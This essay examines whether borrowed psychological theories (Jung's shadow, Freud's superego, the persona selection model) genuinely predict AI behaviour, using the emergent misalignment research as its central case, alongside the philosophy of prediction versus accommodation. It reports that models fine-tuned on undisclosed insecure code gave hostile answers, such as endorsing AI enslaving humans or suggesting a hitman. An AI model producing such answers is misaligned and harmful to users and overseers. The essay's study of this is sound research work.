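# Judging Whether a Psychological Theory Predicts AI Behavior or Only Fits It Afterwards

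## What is borrowed, and what it is applied to

Researchers often explain the behavior of AI models with theories that other people made for human minds. Freud's account of repression, Buddhist accounts of the self, laboratory theories of attention and theories of how children grow up have all found their way into work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A *borrowed theory* is a theory made to explain human minds and applied to the behavior of an AI model. (The phrase has nothing to do with "theory of mind" tests, which check whether a model can reason about what other people believe.)

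Language-model research borrows extensively from psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,006 language-model papers at leading AI venues from 2023 to 2025 that cite psychology, with 2,544 psychology publications among their references. But a psychological theory is usually flexible enough to fit whatever a model has already done, so believing it takes more than a good fit.

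### One behavior, two explanations

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes an odd result first reported in February 2025. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole that the answer did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AIs should enslave humans, or that a person tired of a husband might hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers did not want, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same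 insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class. Researchers call the phenomenon *emergent misalignment*.

Nardo (2023) had proposed one explanation almost two years earlier. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argued that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. (Waluigi is the villainous double of the video-game hero Luigi.) It takes a lot of information to specify a character who is polite, honest, clever and so on, but once you have that character, you can specify its opposite by flipping only a few signs. The post opens with a line from Carl Jung about the "shadow", the disowned part of a personality, which grows darker the less a person lives it out. On this reading, a little training on bad code turned the helpful assistant into its villainous opposite.

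The other explanation was proposed after the finding, in reply to it. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* compares a developer's safety and politeness training to a superego, Freud's name for the inner prohibitions that hold impulses in check. On this account, the new training broke the superego, and the model went back toward raw text prediction, losing its restraint without becoming a villain.

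Both explanations fit the 20% figure, and most readers who met either one on its own would probably find it convincing. The dates don't settle the matter either, because Nardo wrote about opposites in general and someone else had to supply the step from there to 6,000 coding tasks. The researchers who proposed the superego account did test a prediction, that a model with a broken superego should sound more human. They collected 100 responses each from the original and the retrained model, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the retrained model's responses as far more likely to come from a person. But the test prompts, about religion and about acting drunk, closely resembled the ones that had given them the idea. They also listed results that their account did not explain, including that a model trained on sequences of "evil" numbers such as 666 became misaligned too.

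### The four families

Psychoanalytic theories explain behavior through conflicts, mostly unconscious, between what people want and what they have learned to forbid themselves. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) applies this idea to safety training, which it treats as a form of repression with unconscious effects.

Contemplative theories come from meditation traditions, mainly Buddhism, and trace much harmful conduct to a rigid sense of a separate self. The example claim here is partly a design proposal. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a system built from the start with mindfulness, boundless care and a loosely held sense of self may keep itself aligned even as it grows more capable.

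Cognitive theories describe processes such as attention, memory and reasoning, usually based on laboratory experiments. For example, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models: a model can keep a forbidden topic out of its answer while the topic remains active in its internal processing.

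Developmental theories describe how abilities and character form in sequence from infancy. *The Mind in the Machine*, a survey of psychology in language-model research by Liu, Gong and colleagues, covers work that builds on Jean Piaget's account of childhood learning. According to this work, models, like children, master difficult concepts better when the material comes in ordered steps.

Borrowing a theory requires assuming more about a model than borrowing a method does. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend using the techniques of cognitive science to understand these models. An experimenter can give a model a memory test without assuming that it has anything like human memory, but applying a theory of human memory to the model assumes some similarity, at least in how the model will behave.

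A borrowed theory may also have weak support within psychology. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether repression, as Freud described it, happens. Later work on infants and children found many abilities earlier than Piaget's stages allow. Liu and colleagues list several language-model studies that rest on the Myers-Briggs type indicator, a questionnaire that most academic personality psychologists regard as weak. Such a theory could still succeed with models, since a wrong account of people could be a decent account of text by people who believed it. But it has no record of success in psychology to support it, so all the evidence for it has to come from models.

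### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they run it over an enormous body of text, mostly by human writers, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given, such as the opening of a ghost story. In *post-training*, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and rewarding replies that human raters prefer. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a base model or an assistant on a smaller set of examples, such as the 6,000 coding tasks.

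*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching the model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. A *persona* is a consistent character, describable in human terms, that a language model can produce. If this is right, a borrowed theory could be true of the persona, much as a critic can psychoanalyze Hamlet, but false of the machinery that produces it.

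The two stages also give a way to test the explanations of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues repeated the insecure-code training on a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not gone through post-training. It also gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a copy trained on secure code did not. In a talk on the work, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) took this as evidence against the Waluigi explanation, since no developer had yet trained in a good character for the insecure code to flip. The superego account has the same problem, because a base model has no superego to break. The evidence is limited, though. The researchers tried only one base model, and it answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in the code of a web application. A defender of Nardo could also reply that pretraining text is full of helpful characters, and that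 one of those flipped. That may be correct, but it would be an explanation added after the result was known.

A model works only from the numbers set during its training and the text in its *context window*, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. When a new conversation starts, nothing from the last one carries over unless someone puts it into the window as text. This makes it harder to apply theories that assume a person accumulates a past. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a psychiatrist assess its model Claude Mythos Preview, each block of four to six hours took place inside one context window, and the company listed the lack of memory between blocks as a limitation.

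A model's output also depends partly on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Evans's team sampled at temperature 1, and the same model sometimes gave a normal answer and sometimes a misaligned one.

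A model's behavior is therefore a rate, and a single transcript can make a behavior look more or less common than it is. If 20% of a model's answers to a question are misaligned, ten sampled answers will all be harmless about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The superego account began with one harmless answer. The retrained model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it proposed making kindness mandatory. At the reported rate, about four in five answers should be harmless anyway.

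### What human text does to the evidence

Borrowing theories from psychology is reasonable because people wrote the training text. A model that predicts such text well has to capture much about how people behave, for example that someone caught in a lie often tells another. A theory that is right about people should then be right about much of what the model writes, whether or not anything like a mind produced it. In one example from Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Claude wrote as a person would, telling company staff that it would deliver snacks in person, in a navy blazer and a red tie. There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning and seem to encode the misaligned character. Blocking them during fine-tuning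 cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them without any fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

Unfortunately, the same training text also contains the theories. It includes Freud and Jung, meditation manuals, psychology textbooks and many retellings of the white bear experiment. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that items from standard personality questionnaires appear word for word on the web, so a model's answers to them may reflect memorized associations rather than a trait. The same problem arises in open conversation. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) reports that the models Grok and Gemini, questioned as therapy clients, retold their training as a story of injury and vigilance. A theory of trauma would predict this, but so would the fact that people who write about their therapy often write this way.

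Nardo's argument has the same ambiguity. Its epigraph is from Jung, but the argument is based on the statistics of stories, in which a hero usually comes with a villain who has the opposite traits. If the base-model result had supported the argument, it would still have been only weak evidence for Jung's theory of the psyche.

Model behavior that looks psychological can also depend on superficial details of the prompt or training data. Lin describes a study in which models seemed to hold human-like moral preferences, but many of these reversed when other researchers relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A similar problem arose in research on emergent misalignment. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of differences in the length of the training responses. Anyone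 who had already interpreted the sudden recovery psychologically would have been misled by those differences.

### Prediction, accommodation and the competition

A theory *predicts* a finding if the finding follows from the theory and wasn't used to build it or set its adjustable parts. A theory *accommodates* a finding if it was built or adjusted to fit that finding. The same theory can predict some findings and accommodate others. Nardo's post used the rude outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence, so it accommodates those, but it was written well before emergent misalignment was reported.

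*Retrodiction* is deriving a finding that people already knew. It counts as prediction only if nobody used the finding to build the theory. This condition is easy to misjudge when the theory is borrowed. Freud published his account of the superego in 1923, so he cannot have fitted it to GPT-4o. But the explanation also needs the claim that post-training is the model's superego, and that claim was made after the misbehavior. An old theory with a new link to the model can be as thoroughly fitted as a new theory.

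A *rival explanation* is the best account of a finding that doesn't use the borrowed theory. Evans offers one for emergent misalignment. A malicious assistant is more likely than a decent one to write undisclosed security holes, so each training step on such examples makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and no example in the data counteracts this. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model on false but harmless answers. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. In a second experiment, which used single false facts, the models that still internally favored the true fact were the most misaligned. That account doesn't use the concepts of a shadow or superego, and it ties the amount of misalignment to something measurable.

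The *baseline* is the probability that a forecaster without the borrowed theory gives to an outcome. Betley and colleagues had expected their model to learn only the narrow task, so in January 2025 the baseline for broad misalignment was presumably low. A clear forecast of it would have been impressive then, but would not be today. Baselines can also be higher than they look. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model only on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were still misaligned. When they scored one set of answers with different judging rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A theory that predicts only "some misalignment" after unusual training therefore adds very little to the baseline forecast.

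### The steps of the judgment

Whether a borrowed theory has earned belief by predicting something is a matter of seven steps, taken in this order:

1. Check which findings the theory's authors built it on, including the findings behind its link to the model. Only a finding with *use-novelty*, one that the theory entails but that nobody built it to fit, can count as a successful prediction.
2. Derive a prediction that could fail. This requires *bridging assumptions*, statements that link a term of the human theory, such as "repression", to something measurable in a model.
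3. Rule out simpler explanations, starting with imitation of the training text.
4. Run the test so that nobody can steer the result. The aim is a *severe test*, one that the claim would probably fail if it were false.
5. Score the result against the baseline. What the theory gains is *predictive credit*, the support that comes from correct predictions that its rivals made less probable.
6. If the prediction fails, decide whether to blame the theory, a bridging assumption or the test, and check whether any repair leads to a new prediction.
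7. State what the credit covers: which models, which behaviors, and which part of the theory.

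## Why a successful prediction can count for more than a fit

All seven steps assume that a theory gains more support by predicting a finding than by fitting it afterwards. Some philosophers deny this. If they are right, the superego account of emergent misalignment is no weaker for having come after the misbehavior, and its support depends only on how well it fits and how plausible it was to begin with.

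### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The dispute took its modern form in England in the 1840s. William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, thought a theory must be true if it correctly predicts facts of a different kind from those its author had in mind, because such a coincidence could not be an accident. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers made much of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the later debate from this exchange.

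Whewell claimed too much, because false theories sometimes predict surprising facts. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, give the example of Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits. Nobody had ever explained why the formula should hold, but it gave roughly the right distance for Uranus and the right place for the asteroid belt. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune, far from where the formula predicted.

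The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Mill's side a clearer argument, writing in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He explained that people believe in it because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some reason for proposing it, whereas someone who proposes it afterwards may have nothing to go on but the data. Theories proposed before the data were seen therefore do tend to have better support, but that support comes from the earlier reasons together with the data. If a theory was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing to its support.

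Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds that a theory is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the finding if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Neither the date of the theory nor the date of the finding enters the calculation. If the ratio is ten, a theory with good earlier grounds, at odds of 1 to 4 (20%), rises to 10 to 4 (71%), while a mere guess, at odds of 1 to 99 (1%), rises to 10 to 99 (9%).

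The earlier grounds for believing a borrowed theory are mostly its record with humans. A well-tested theory of human memory therefore starts with much more support than Freud's account of repression, though nobody knows how much of that support carries over to a language model.

Still, Keynes's view is hard to reconcile with how people react to cheating. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects some data, adjusts her theory to fit them, and then publicly announces the result as a prediction. She repeats the experiment, and the prediction comes true. Most people would say that she has claimed more support for her theory than she has, but if Keynes is right, she has lied only about something incidental.

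### Better in itself, or a sign of something else

*Predictivism* is the view that a finding generally supports a theory more if the theory predicted it. According to *strong predictivism*, prediction itself adds support, even if two cases are alike in every other way. According to *weak predictivism*, prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as the theory having come from a reliable method, so anyone who could check that other thing directly would not need to know whether the theory predicted the finding.

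Syrjänen (2022) reports in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that almost everyone in this debate has now given up the main argument for strong predictivism. According to that argument, only a theory's truth can explain why it fits a finding that its author did not use. If the author did use the finding, the author's effort explains the fit, and there is no need to suppose that the theory is true. But these two explanations do not compete. A detective may use DNA from the scene to work out who the murderer is, and the same DNA is then excellent evidence that the detective is right.

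Some philosophers went further and held that a finding gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such a finding never had a chance of refuting the theory. There are simple counterexamples, such as one in Howson's *Reply to Hudson* (2007). Someone takes all the balls out of an urn, counts r white and s black, and concludes that the proportion of white balls was r/(r + s). The data prove this conclusion even though the person used nothing else to reach it.

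Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, makes the same point with a list of test scores from a class. If you work out the average by adding up the scores and dividing, the average you announce will fit the scores whatever they are. Mayo also identifies Giere's mistake, which is to infer from this that your claim would fit the scores even if it were false. A false claim about the average would not match the scores.

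The ban on known evidence also has odd consequences. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, imagines a theory that has predicted many findings, and that someone then modifies to fit one more. Because the new version was designed to fit all of the findings, old and new, it would have no support under the ban, though it is plainly an improvement on the old version.

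These counterexamples support borrowed theories less than they might seem to. An urn of black and white balls certainly has some proportion of white ones, and a class certainly has an average, so we needed the data only to find the number. But nobody knows in advance that a language model has a superego whose strength researchers only need to measure.

Howson quantifies the difference between a rigid theory that entails a finding and a flexible theory with a setting that its author adjusts until it entails the same finding. If the finding is no more or less probable under the flexible theory, before adjustment, than it was in general, the adjusted theory ends up exactly as probable as the flexible theory was at the start. The rigid theory's probability rises to its starting probability divided by that of the finding. For example, if both theories start at 10% and the finding had a 25% chance,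 the rigid theory rises to 40% and the flexible one stays at 10%.

Keynes is still partly right. If the rigid theory had started at 1%, it would have reached only 4%, and the flexible theory would still be ahead. But the rigid theory gains because nobody had to adjust it to produce the finding, not because of its earlier grounds or when the finding became known. The calculation would be the same if the finding had been in textbooks for years.

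### The coin caller

The best-known argument for weak predictivism uses coin tosses. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes two people. One watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. The other writes down 100 results before the coin is tossed, with heads as the 100th, and the first 99 tosses match the list. Both people have asserted the same 100 results, and the same 99 tosses support them. Yet the people Maher asked thought the first person had about an even chance of being right about the 100th toss, and the second was almost certain to be right.

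Suppose one person in a million has a reliable method for calling coin tosses and everyone else guesses. If you pick someone at random, the odds that they have the method are 1 to 999,999. They then call 20 tosses in advance and get them all right. Someone with the method would certainly do this, while a guesser would do it one time in 2^20, or 1,048,576. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,048,576, and the new odds are 1,048,576 to 999,999, so the probability that this person has the method is about 51%.

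Suppose instead that the person watches the 20 tosses first and then recites them. Anyone could do this with or without the method, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the person has the method remains one in a million. The successful caller has about a 76% chance of being right about the next toss (51% for having the method, plus half of the remaining 49%), while the reciter's chance is still 50%.

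The result depends heavily on the number of correct calls. Ten would raise the probability that the method is reliable only to about 0.1%, while thirty would raise it to 99.9%. The result also depends on assumptions that Maher spells out. You must be unsure whether the method works, because if you already know, the calls add nothing. And forecasting without seeing the data must not itself suggest that the method is unreliable. If careful researchers always looked at the data first and only cranks made forecasts, a correct forecast might be worth less than a careful fit.

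A more practical worry is that when many people guess, one of them may succeed by luck. Howson points out that if enough computers print different sequences, one of them is certain to match the tosses, even if there is no chance that any of them has a method. Eric Barnes, another philosopher, made a similar objection about a community of people calling tosses, in which the successful caller looks like a lottery winner. If a million people all guess, the chance that at least one of them calls 20 tosses correctly is about 61%, so you learn very little from hearing only that somebody did it.

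Many people have published guesses about how language models will behave, and readers mostly hear about the ones that came true. Nardo's post about villainous opposites came out almost two years before the emergent misalignment findings. To judge how impressive that is, you would want to know how many equally confident posts from the same period turned out wrong.

Maher thinks the coin example also applies to real theories, such as Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In the 1871 version, Mendeleev left gaps and described three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Chemists were skeptical of such patterns. When one of them had presented a "law of octaves" for the elements a few years earlier, someone asked him whether he had tried alphabetical order. But after the discovery of gallium and then scandium, much as Mendeleev had described them, confidence in his third element rose sharply.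 The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before the third element was found. The table already covered 62 elements, and Maher argues that two more could hardly have made such a difference unless people gave special weight to predictions.

Howson accepts the reasoning about coins but disagrees about Mendeleev. A coin caller's method is hidden, so we can assess it only by seeing whether the calls come true. But anyone could read Mendeleev's theory, and it entailed the new elements regardless of when they were found. On this view, the discoveries were impressive because they were so improbable if the theory was false. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, similarly concludes that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence counts. The history doesn't settle the question. Douglas and Magnus review a long dispute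 over whether the predictions or the table's fit with known facts did more to persuade chemists.

Borrowed theories usually lie somewhere between the coin caller and the periodic table. An interpreter has to use judgment to get from Freud's writings to a prediction of what GPT-4o will do after 6,000 coding tasks, and another interpreter might make a different prediction. To the extent that the prediction depends on the interpreter's judgment, the interpreter is like the coin caller, and a record of correct predictions made in advance is about the only way to check that judgment.

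### When the difference disappears

Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. As before, one person predicts the tosses and another sees them before making a prediction, and both say that the pattern will continue. Most people would trust both of them about equally on the 100th toss.

Lange's explanation is that a random-looking list of results is probably an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of unconnected claims such as "the sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number." Evidence that the sun contains helium is no reason to believe that 17 is prime, and likewise the first 99 results on a random-looking list are no reason to believe the last. But if someone predicts such a list correctly, you start to suspect that something you haven't noticed connects the results. With the alternating sequence, you can see the connection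 without a successful prediction.

The earlier numbers also apply to the rule "the tosses alternate, starting with tails." If its initial chance of being true is one in a million, twenty results that follow it raise that chance to about 51%, even if nobody predicted them. The rule is simple enough that you could have listed it as a possibility before the first toss.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange suggests that fitting a theory to known results tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions. This could happen with the superego account, which did not explain why training on "evil" numbers also made a model misaligned. A defender could add that such numbers weaken the superego too. The account would then fit both findings, but the finding about insecure code would not support the added claim about numbers.

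### Fudging, aim and severity

If prediction is a sign of something else, there should be an account of what that is. Peter Lipton's answer is that it is a sign that nobody has fudged the theory. His argument has four premises:

1. A theorist who knows a result can bend a theory until it fits.
2. Bending often produces a theory that hangs together badly or clashes with other things people know.
3. Scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory hangs together, especially when it is their own.
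4. A theorist who did not use a result cannot have bent the theory to fit it.

A correct prediction therefore gives some assurance against fudging that an accommodation does not. The standard example of a fudge comes from the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When chemists established that some things gain weight as they burn, defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

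If readers could see a fudge like that for themselves, they could mark the theory down without knowing any dates, so the argument depends on the third premise. That premise looks quite safe for borrowed theories, because an interpreter can stretch the meaning of terms like "shadow" and "repression" a long way without creating an obvious flaw, and the result may read as smoothly as the original.

Roger White asks why a theorist who could have picked any number of theories picked one that entails the finding. She may have designed it to do so, or her way of choosing theories may be well aimed at the truth, as a good archer's shots are at the target. If she did not design the theory to fit, her success is evidence of good aim. If she did, her success is no such evidence, because she would have succeeded however bad her aim was. Evidence of good aim matters because it gives us reason to believe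 the rest of what her theory entails.

White thinks a successful prediction keeps this advantage even for people who know everything the scientific community knows, because nobody can be completely sure how reliable the community's methods are. The main difficulty is again the number of theorists. Syrjänen argues that when many people compete over a long time to produce successful theories, some will succeed without being close to the truth, so success is an unreliable guide to it.

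Mayo judges a theory by whether it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. A theory that correctly predicts a surprising finding has often passed such a test, because the finding would be improbable if the theory were false. But a claim can also pass a severe test with the data used to build it, as when someone calculates the average of a set of test scores from the scores themselves. Fitted claims deserve suspicion when the method used to find them would probably have produced a good fit even if they were false. Mayo's example is a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting, and reported several strong correlations. If researchers check 100 unrelated pairs, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one significant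 correlation.

A claim can pass a severe test even if nobody predicted the result it explains. In the work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues did not foresee broad misalignment. But if training on code in general, or on insecure code of any kind, had caused it, their comparison models would have become misaligned too. So the claim that *undisclosed* insecure code was responsible passed a fairly severe test. The superego account did predict more human-sounding answers, but that prediction faced only a weak test, since a model might well sound more human merely because the new training had disrupted its usual assistant manner.

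Douglas and Magnus object that severity is often hard to assess. You have to know how the test could have gone wrong, and outside a controlled experiment there may be sources of error nobody has thought of. This is a problem for anyone reading transcripts of a single long conversation with a chatbot, but less of one for researchers who can train a second model that differs from the first in only one respect.

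### An advantage for accommodation

All of these arguments assume that the data are accurate and concern whether someone has adjusted the theory to fit them. Dellsén points out that a scientist who has made a prediction also has a motive to make the data agree with it, by inventing results, dropping awkward ones, or seeing what she hopes to see. A scientist who has no theory yet can't do this, so, other things being equal, accommodated data are more likely to be accurate than predicted data, and this makes the theory more likely to be true.

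To work out how much more likely, Dellsén uses a version of Bayes' rule, due to Richard Jeffrey, for data that may be wrong. Write H for the hypothesis and D for the claim that the data are as reported:

new P(H) = P(H if D) × new P(D) + P(H if not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose that H has a 60% chance of being true if the data are accurate and a 20% chance if they are not. If you are 95% confident in the data, the probability of H is 58%. It falls to 52% if you are only 80% confident because the scientist had a prediction to defend.

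This shaping can be unintentional. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of electric sparks. More than 40 French scientists reported detecting N-rays too, although they do not exist. Deliberate fraud also happens often enough to matter. Dellsén cites a 2009 review of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

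Dellsén thinks that in most cases prediction and accommodation each have their own advantage, and that there is no obvious way to tell which is greater. The advantage he attributes to accommodation disappears if you collected the data yourself, and it shrinks if others can easily check the data. Data from language models should often be easy to check, since anyone with access to the same model can ask it the same questions repeatedly. But much of the room for error is in scoring the answers. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the choice of judging rules alone more than tripled the misalignment rate, and a researcher with a prediction to defend has a motive to prefer the rules that favor it.

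The argument also assumes that the people who collected the data had no theory in mind. Someone who already believes that chatbots repress things, and reads transcripts until a suitable passage turns up, has chosen the data to suit the theory. If that person then adjusts the theory to fit the passage, the result has the weaknesses of both methods.

### What to look for when the date settles nothing

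Philosophers still disagree about how much advantage prediction has over fitting known evidence. Douglas and Magnus take a pluralist view, in which a correct prediction is a sign of several merits at once, including that the theory isn't fitted too closely to noise in the data, that it is relevant to facts nobody had connected with it, and that its assumptions are sound. Syrjänen thinks prediction also has problems that leave its advantage modest and limited to special circumstances, and that accommodating more evidence can often outweigh it.

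For borrowed theories, Douglas and Magnus seem to have the better case. They argue mainly that scientists rarely have a theory spelled out fully enough to inspect its merits directly. Psychological theories of AI behavior are less fully spelled out than most. But Syrjänen's doubts are a good reason not to rely only on whether a prediction came before the result. A judge can also ask more direct questions.

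One test is whether a stranger could derive the finding from the published theory. If so, it matters little whether the finding came before or after the theory. If only the author or a sympathetic interpreter can derive it, the judge should ask for that person's record of forecasts, including the failures. The judge can also imagine the opposite result. If a model avoiding a topic counts as repression, and a model repeatedly returning to it counts as the repressed material coming back, then neither result supports the theory, even if someone forecast it well in advance.

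The judge should also find out who scored the model's answers, whether the scorers knew what the theory required, and how many other people were making forecasts at the time. Nardo's post does well on its date but poorly on the stranger's derivation, because someone else made the step to insecure code. The superego account does poorly on both.

An author cannot have based a theory on a finding that nobody had yet made. When the theory came after the finding, the dates are much weaker evidence of whether the author used it, because the author may have known about the finding and not used it, or absorbed it without noticing.

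## Checking which findings the theory was built on

You can find out which findings a theory's authors built it on by asking four questions, in this order:

1. When did someone first publish the theory in a form that other people could apply? If the link to the model came later, as with the claim that post-training is a superego, the link has its own date.
2. When did each supporting finding become known?
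3. If the finding came first, did the authors use it to build the theory, and did they need it?
4. Who had publicly backed the theory before the finding came out, and on what evidence?

Anyone can answer the first two questions from the published record. The other two are harder to answer, and they matter most when the finding is older than the theory.

### Four kinds of novelty

Philosophers disagree about what makes a finding count as novel, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several definitions. A finding has *temporal novelty* if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. It has *problem novelty*, an idea from the philosopher Elie Zahar, if it was not part of the problem that the theorist set out to solve. It has *use-novelty* if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if they knew about it and hoped to explain it. It has *endorsement novelty*, proposed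 by Eric Barnes, if someone, not necessarily the theorist, publicly gave the theory a high probability based on evidence that did not include the finding.

Mercury's orbit is a novel finding under some of these definitions but not others. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this since 1859, and Einstein didn't complete general relativity, which explains the shift, until 1915, so the finding had no temporal novelty. It probably had no problem novelty either, since Einstein had hoped for years that a new theory of gravity would account for it. But Zahar counted it as novel because Einstein did not use it to construct his theory. Endorsement novelty depends on whose endorsement you consider. Einstein worked out Mercury's orbit a week before he presented his final equations, so his own confidence in them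 rested partly on that result.

Use-novelty is the definition of novelty that matters most for borrowed theories, but it seems to depend on what the theorist was thinking. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions don't affect how well supported a theory is.

John Worrall avoids this problem by asking whether you needed the finding to reach the theory. His example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. You can calculate that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands that appears when the light passes through two slits. The theory then fits the bands, but because you used them to set the wavelength, they support this version of the theory only if you already had other grounds for the wave theory. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that supports the wave theory itself,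 because there was nothing left to adjust.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published on February 23, 2026, is a good theory to check this way. It is a theory about AI assistants, but it would justify applying theories of the human mind to them. If an assistant's behavior comes mostly from a simulated character, and such characters have roughly human psychologies, then what we know about people should help us predict what the assistant will do. Marks and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning. They also list the findings that seem to count against their model, which makes it easier to check than most theories.

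The most useful part for prediction is the rule that training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Evans's explanation of emergent misalignment applies the same rule to insecure code.

The rule resembles Bayes' theorem, with each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious character is twice as likely as a decent one to write each insecure answer. Ten examples would multiply the odds by 1,024 and make them about even, and twenty would make malice more than 99.9% likely. After 6,000 examples there should be almost no doubt left, yet the retrained GPT-4o still gave normal answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is probably too strong, but they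 give no numbers for a looser one, so their rule predicts which way the Assistant will change but not by how much.

They also credit the general idea to Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, and to several later authors. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the 2022 view as saying that a model can play many characters, all short-lived products of role-play. The newer view gives a special place to one character, the Assistant.

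### Dating the evidence

Marks and colleagues rely heavily on cases in which narrow training had surprisingly wide effects. The table lists the main ones.

| Finding | First reported | Explanation under the persona selection model |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German does so when told to act as Pangolin | 2023 | Facts about a character affect how the model plays it |
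| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Undisclosed security holes suggest a malicious character |
| *Inoculation prompting*: training on bad answers does less harm if the training prompts ask for them | 2025 | Writing insecure code on request suggests an obedient character |
| A model trained to use archaic bird names states that the United States has 38 states | December 2025 | Archaic names suggest a nineteenth-century speaker |

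All four findings came out before February 2026, so none has temporal novelty for the theory as Marks and colleagues stated it. The findings also lack endorsement novelty through these researchers, who cite all four in their published case for the theory.

The verdict changes if you date the theory to 2022, because every finding in the table came after that. But emergent misalignment doesn't follow from the 2022 idea alone. If the context determines which character a model plays, you would expect a prompt full of bad code to produce more bad code. To predict that a model trained on bad code will praise the enslavement of humans in a fresh conversation, you also need the rule about training. Marks and colleagues credit their forerunners with the general idea, but not with predicting emergent misalignment or inoculation prompting.

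Before publishing the first result, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. A surprise rating is not a probability, and we can't infer from it what a committed follower of janus would have said. Still, if emergent misalignment had followed plainly from ideas already well known in the field, more researchers would probably have expected it.

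It also helps to imagine the opposite result. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, a defender of the persona account could have said that it had learned to play a careless programmer, since most insecure code comes from programmers who mean no harm. This excuse would have been weaker than it sounds, because the model was adding security holes that nobody had asked for, and even a slightly higher chance of malice should have slightly raised the rate of malicious answers. But I doubt that anyone would have given up the theory because the model stayed friendly.

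The persona account does better on the other findings. If you use emergent misalignment to settle the rule about training, as Worrall's physicist uses the two slits to settle the wavelength, anyone can then derive the inoculation prompting and bird name results from the rule without adjusting it. Neither result was needed to state the rule, although Marks and colleagues knew of both, and Betley's original comparison with requested insecure code had already pointed toward the inoculation result.

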